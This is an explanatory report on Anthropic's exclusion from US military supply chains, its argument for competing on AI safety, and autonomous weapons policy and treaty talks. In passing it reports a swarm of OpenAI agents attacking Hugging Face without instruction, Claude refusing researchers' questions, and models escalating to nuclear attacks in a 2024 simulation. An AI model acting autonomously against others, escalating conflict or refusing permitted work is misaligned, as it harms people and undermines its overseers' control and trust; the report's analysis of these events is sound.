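Officials usually reserve the supply chain label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label allowed the department to stop buying Claude and to bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has established a figure.

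The courts could reach opposite results because the department used two laws against Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public criticism, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. That law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the law before the Washington court refers to "any person", so the majority there held that the government didn't need to show bad intent. The majority also concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

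The government's best argument was that Claude might not be reliable. It cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found this concern reasonable. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version of Claude after delivery.

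The Defense Department could replace Anthropic, but not quickly. The military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In September, six months after the order to remove Claude, the department was still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A spokesperson later said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

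The companies that could replace Anthropic are not obviously less scrupulous. OpenAI, which also supplies the department, says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company published these limits in July. If the limits work as OpenAI describes, the military lost Anthropic but kept a supplier with much the same two prohibitions. Anthropic's refusal would then have prevented little directly, but it may have made it harder for OpenAI to accept a contract without limits.

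Similarly worded bans can differ greatly in who decides what they mean, and a ban restrains the customer less when the customer interprets it. A supplier that can declare an operation against its terms has a kind of veto, which the department was unwilling to accept from Anthropic. OpenAI's statement says companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone".

On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that it would not allow Claude to be used to manage battles or develop weapons, a broader list than the two prohibitions in the court's opinion. Two days earlier, the government had asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels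 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

Even with a complete victory in court, Anthropic would not regain its influence over military AI. Judge Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to reject Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. Anthropic could influence how the military used Claude only as long as the military wanted to keep using it, so its position was much like George's would be if he took the job and then refused a project.

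### Anthropic's case for competing

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees who thought a company concerned with safety should be among the leaders in AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how developers build it. He writes that by building AI carefully, Anthropic could leave the world at less risk from it than if the company had never existed.

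Amodei calls the method a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and its reputation attracts staff its competitors want. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

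Amodei says the strategy works best if Anthropic is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's example lowers the risk of an AI disaster, or how much the added speed raises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk would be 20 per cent without Anthropic and that its example lowers it to 18 per cent. The company then reduces the overall risk only if the speed it adds raises the risk by less than 2 percentage points.

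He also argues that if nobody careful builds AI, authoritarian states will end up controlling it. That is a reason for some company in a democracy to build it, but OpenAI and Google would be building it even if Anthropic had never existed. To justify its own part in the race, Anthropic has to show that it makes the others more careful, or that it has taken the place of someone less careful.

The events of autumn 2026 give some evidence that joining the race can help a company influence its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democracies coordinate the pace of development, and that they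 then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI its own reasons to act. Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, and Chinese critics saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

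*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to race both to superintelligence and on safety. That is a bad tradeoff if, as thezvi believes, the best safety practices are still far from good enough. thezvi also says that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them access to everything employees can see.

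Others point to Anthropic's financial interests. The company was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the tension between asking for a slower pace and asking investors to pay for more powerful models. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November. A commercial motive doesn't make the warning false, but shareholders who bought into a fast-growing company may object if it slows down for long.

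Amodei's argument depends on his promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic's record on such promises in 2026 is mixed. In February it rewrote its safeguards policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition follows from the argument about replaceability, since a pause achieves less if a rival immediately does the same work. But it also means the promise no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is greatest.

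In November, however, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, a six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead.

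The delay is better evidence than a promise, because Anthropic lost time while its competitors were close behind. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect the delay to cost the company much.

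thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would recognise that AI could not be built safely, or why he would then stop. Anthropic could make the promise easier to check by stating in advance which findings would make it stop, and by letting outside evaluators decide whether it had reached them. Without that, the people judging whether to stop are the ones who have already decided that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race.

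## Autonomous weapons and military AI

Armies now have to choose between weaker and stronger versions of weapons that find and attack targets. A person approves each attack in the weaker version, while in the stronger one a person activates the weapon and it then attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description, such as a type of vehicle or a radar signal. The person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

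An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous. Noah Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The table below sorts weapons by who chooses the target and whether anyone can still stop the attack.

| Degree of autonomy | Who or what chooses the target | What a person can do after launch |
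|---|---|---|
| **Remote control** | The operator | Steer the weapon or call it off while the radio link lasts |
| **Automatic final approach** | The operator | Little or nothing once the link breaks |
| **Supervised autonomy** | The weapon | Stop an attack, if there is time to notice a mistake |
| **Unsupervised autonomy** | The weapon | Nothing |

### Jamming and speed

Operators usually fly drones by radio. Defenders can block the signal with jammers, which they often keep close to the target. A drone that needs its operator's approval while the signal is jammed can't get it.

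Suppose, with invented numbers, that a remotely controlled drone hits its target 60 per cent of the time if its link holds and never if the link breaks, while an autonomous drone hits 30 per cent of the time either way. The autonomous drone is more effective once jammers break more than half of the links. If they break 80 per cent, 1,000 remotely controlled drones make 120 hits and 1,000 autonomous ones make 300. If 2 per cent of the autonomous drones also hit something they shouldn't, such as an ambulance, there are 20 wrongful strikes, which an army that is losing ground may accept.

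However, an army can keep human approval despite jamming. Russian and Ukrainian forces also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the operator keeps control throughout the flight.

Speed matters most in defence. If 40 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to approve each interception, the operator can approve only 12. A supervised system could fire at all 40 while the operator watched for mistakes. Speed is a much weaker reason to automate an attack on a bridge, because an operator can take ten minutes to decide without losing the target.

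Haste can also weaken human control without any change in the rules. A person who has to approve a computer's suggestion every few seconds can't check much, so the weapon may come close to choosing its own targets even though someone presses a button each time.

### Evidence from Ukraine

The best-documented autonomous capability in the war between Russia and Ukraine is a drone's automatic final approach to its target. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), citing the Guardian, describes semi-autonomous drones with this "last-mile" capability, in which AI takes over the steering only as the drone closes in. The capability is a response to jamming. If the operator has already chosen the target, a person has still approved the attack, but it may be impossible to cancel if a civilian walks into view.

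Broader claims are harder to check. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes both sides as rapidly deploying drones and interceptors "powered by autonomous AI", which could mean anything from steering to choosing targets. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that the V2U, a Russian drone, could search for and select targets by itself. The service had examined the wreckage, so its claim is worth taking seriously. But the drone's powerful onboard computer only suggests what it can do, and doesn't establish how often Russian troops let it choose targets.

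Investigators would need a drone's software or a record of its mission to show that it chose its own target. Video of a drone hitting a tank after losing its link would look the same whether the drone or an operator had picked the tank. Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to sell drones, and armies may hide it to avoid legal trouble. Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in particular attacks.

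The war has therefore shown that armies want autonomy to defeat jamming. Outsiders have no reliable figures from it on how often weapons select their own targets, or how often they select the wrong ones.

### What American policy requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets. The policy is therefore looser than keeping a human "in the loop", which American officials often say they do.

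The Directive does restrict autonomous weapons in other ways. Three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Realistic tests must give confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop attacking or request further instructions from an operator.

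Some weapons don't need this senior review. One exemption covers weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. Another covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The argument from speed is most convincing for this second group.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Directive for leaving the language about human judgment as ambiguous as it was in 2012. The vagueness is useful because a missile interceptor requires far less supervision than an armed drone over a city. But it also allows a later government to decide that very little human judgment is appropriate.

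In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", though relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, which describes future systems rather than current ones.

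In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

### Delay against flaws

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had already weighed speed against safety in an AI strategy memorandum that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to approach risk trade-offs as if the country were at war. He also wanted suppliers' latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

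The Directive is department policy, not law, and the memorandum doesn't rule out waiving the Directive's reviews. But Hegseth didn't authorise weapons to attack without approval. Most of the memorandum is about data, computing power, hiring, and giving AI tools to three million staff. Its "any lawful use" clause led to the dispute with Anthropic.

Whether delay is worse than a flaw depends on what the system does. As a hypothetical example, if three months of extra testing cut the chance of a serious failure from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the testing would be worthwhile whenever the failure would do more than 25 times as much harm as the delay. A failure in software that drafts reports probably wouldn't do that much harm, but one that led a weapon to fire on a neutral ship easily could. Hegseth gave the same answer for both kinds of system, and the memorandum includes no estimate of the risk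 from delay or from flaws.

The memorandum also takes the race for granted. Hegseth predicted that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and repeatedly mentioned adversaries, but the public text doesn't name any or describe what they are building. He believed that the United States was ahead, and the Department of War promised to extend that lead in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a larger lead lets the leader take more care, so a government that thinks it is ahead has less reason to accept flawed systems than one that thinks it is behind.

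The Decoder reports that a strategy for warships and Marine units makes the same trade-off and calls for AI that keeps working when an enemy jams or cuts communications. In those conditions, nobody at headquarters can correct a mistake.

On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the command is still a concept, but the office behind it can already influence spending and testing. The army wants to speed up work on several autonomous systems, including "autonomous fires", to field them by the 2028 financial year. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for the command by early December.

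### What rivals are building

Much less is known about Chinese weapons than about American plans. FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy institute, describes how China uses state-directed projects, competitions and purchasing to turn civilian AI into military systems, then spreads the successful ones through contracts and military experiments. This is evidence of a serious effort to put AI into the armed forces, but it doesn't show how much autonomy any Chinese weapon has or whether commanders would use it.

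China's diplomacy is ambiguous too. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defined them as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, which is so narrow that a ban might have prohibited few weapons anyone wanted.

Russia has a more immediate reason to build autonomous weapons, since it is fighting an enemy that jams its drones. It has also resisted binding international rules, but so has the United States, and this resistance shows only that a government wants to remain free to build such weapons.

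The forecast that rivals will build some autonomous weapons is therefore much more likely to be right than the forecast of a German atomic bomb was. Drones are cheap, several countries make them, and overcoming jamming is an advantage in a major war. It is less certain that rivals will build weapons that choose which people to kill, since a rival that lets drones steer themselves for the last kilometre has not necessarily decided to let them choose targets.

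### The case for building them

People who want democracies to build autonomous weapons usually begin with deterrence. If a rival can launch more drones than human operators can handle, a state that requires human approval for every interception may look easy to defeat. Autonomous weapons could also reduce the number of soldiers a country needs.

Some supporters think autonomous weapons could make war more humane. They argue, in the Lowy Institute article's summary, that designers can train machines to avoid civilians and that machines don't get tired, angry or vengeful. Critics answer that telling a fighter from a civilian often requires understanding the situation. A man with a rifle may be guarding his sheep or trying to surrender. Bad data or an enemy's deception could also cause the same mistake in thousands of weapons at once, whereas human soldiers tend to make different mistakes.

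Supporters also argue that a country has to build these weapons to influence the rules for using them. They say a democracy with working systems can show how to test them and can refuse to sell them to reckless buyers. If it abstains, they argue, less scrupulous governments will set the standard.

Directive 3000.09 gives this argument some support, because the United States adopted public rules while it was developing the technology. But the Pentagon can rewrite those rules when they become inconvenient. The United States has also opposed a binding treaty that many countries with far less advanced weapons want. Building the weapons has given it more influence over the negotiations, and it has used that influence mainly to keep its freedom to build them.

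Exports make national standards harder to maintain. Israel has supplied its Harpy, an autonomous drone that attacks radars, to countries including South Korea and India. Human Rights Watch points out that the United States would lose exclusive control over any autonomous weapons that left the country. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people. Small drones need no silo or submarine, so more capable versions may spread faster than earlier strategic weapons did.

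The case for building autonomous weapons is therefore strongest for defences against missiles and drones. They can react quickly enough to stop fast attacks, they don't need to target people, and a rival that doesn't attack has less to fear from them. This case doesn't extend to drones that hunt soldiers across a wide area.

### Less time to decide

Autonomous weapons could make it harder to stop a crisis. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's 2012 directive on such weapons, has warned of a "flash war" in which two sides' systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. He compares it to a flash crash, in which trading programs drive share prices down in minutes. No one has the authority to halt two armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

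Even rare errors could matter if encounters are frequent. Suppose, using invented numbers, the ships of two navies meet 2,000 times a year and each side's system misclassifies a harmless approach as an attack once in 100,000 meetings.

| Who decides to fire | Chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years |
|---|---|
| The systems, by themselves | 33% |
| Hurried officers who catch half of the mistakes | 18% |
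| Officers who catch nine mistakes in ten | 4% |

If the other side's ships also return fire automatically, a single mistake could become a battle before either government knows about it.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to examine whether automatic firing might sometimes prevent war. In his thought experiment, as the Lowy Institute article describes it, the American ships blockading Cuba carry autonomous weapons that will fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade line. If Soviet leaders know this, they alone decide whether to start a war, which might make them turn back.

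Soviet leaders may not believe the threat, because they can see the ships but not the software. They may think the Americans are bluffing and sail on. The weapons might also fire by accident. A threat that depends on software deters only if the rival can be sure what the software will do, and the state making the threat would rarely want to let the rival inspect it.

### Asking an AI for advice

Officials may also ask AI models for advice about these choices. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented dilemmas involving AI. In one, a defence minister and a rival must each choose between a verifiable limit on lethal autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, with payoffs that form a prisoner's dilemma. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit.

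Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action that was best for both sides together 98 per cent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2 per cent of the time. The average was 47 per cent. Two ministers who gave the same facts to different models might therefore receive opposite advice.

Choosing to accelerate is not necessarily bad advice for the minister's own country, since in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by building, whether or not the other side builds. The results are more worrying for the assurance game, where restraint is best for a side if its rival also holds back. The models chose the jointly best action in that game only 57 per cent of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one of the 15 models tested, wrote the dilemmas, and players chose only once, so the percentages don't predict how a model would perform in a real ministry. But they are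 a good reason to ask more than one model, and to test how each responds to decisions that have no real consequences.

Models have also escalated conflicts in simulations. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five models acted as national decision-makers. All of them escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most launched violent or nuclear attacks in a few runs.

### Negotiations

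In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government could inspect the other's systems, and the statement put no limits on conventional weapons. Both leaders gave up little by agreeing, because a leader has strong reasons to want control over the country's own nuclear weapons. Like the American nuclear withdrawals of 1991, the agreement shows that rivals can agree without inspections when they give up little by showing restraint.

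Talks on autonomous weapons have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose protocols include the ban on blinding lasers. Its members can adopt new rules only by consensus. Support for negotiations grew quickly before the November 2026 review conference, although the largest military powers remained reluctant.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 states say they are ready to negotiate from the experts' draft |
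| Late 2025 | 156 states back a UN resolution urging the Convention to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation" |
| August 2026 | Campaigners count more than 70 states ready to negotiate from it |
| 4 September 2026 | The Convention's expert group adopts its final report by consensus |
| October 2026 | 163 states back a UN call to negotiate an instrument |

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported the earlier joint statement and resolution (2025) and made the later count of states (2026). The date of the expert report comes from a United Nations transcript.

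The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. Delegates were still arguing over a few words at 4 a.m. on 21 November.

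Under a compromise, government experts will spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons and will recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), though the UN had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest, so its proposal would still allow many defensive systems.

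LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Yet few countries have a stronger military reason to want autonomous drones. Ukraine may have thought that limits would hurt Russia more, or that Russia was certain to block them, in which case it gave up nothing by supporting them. Even so, a state under attack didn't treat its need for drones as a reason to reject all limits on them.

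Some observers suggest negotiating outside the Convention, where no single country could block a treaty. Governments banned anti-personnel mines that way in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage other countries from buying the weapons even if the main military powers didn't join. But countries next to a heavily armed rival would face the same temptation to leave.

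### Why software is harder to limit than missiles

No one has a test for what an AI system will do that is equivalent to the measurements used to verify missile treaties. Inspectors can count missiles, measure them and watch a factory destroy them. Under the INF Treaty, they also learned to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside, by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that experts on both sides could check such a measurement against an objective standard.

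A drone that needs human approval to attack may be physically identical to one that doesn't. Inspectors would have to examine the software to tell them apart, but a state that opened its software to a rival would also reveal how to deceive or disable its weapons. Even if the state agreed to an inspection, it could load a different version the next day. And experts can't predict everything an AI model will do from its code.

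Cheating would also be quick. Building 500 forbidden missiles would require factories and probably take years, but a state with 10,000 drones that need human approval to attack might remove that requirement with a software update, leaving its rival little time to respond.

Use in war would not necessarily expose a violation either. The ban on blinding lasers also has no inspections, but eye injuries would be evidence of a violation. A strike by an autonomous drone can leave the same wreckage as one that a person approved.

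Governments could instead limit things that outsiders can see. They might keep armed uncrewed ships a certain distance from each other's coasts, or keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft. Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, in which states share information without accepting limits. A state could tell its rivals how it tests autonomous weapons, or keep sealed records of who approved each attack and open some of them after a disputed strike. A government determined to cheat could forge the records. These measures would be more useful between governments that both prefer to keep people in control of their weapons, and give up that control only because each suspects that the other already has.
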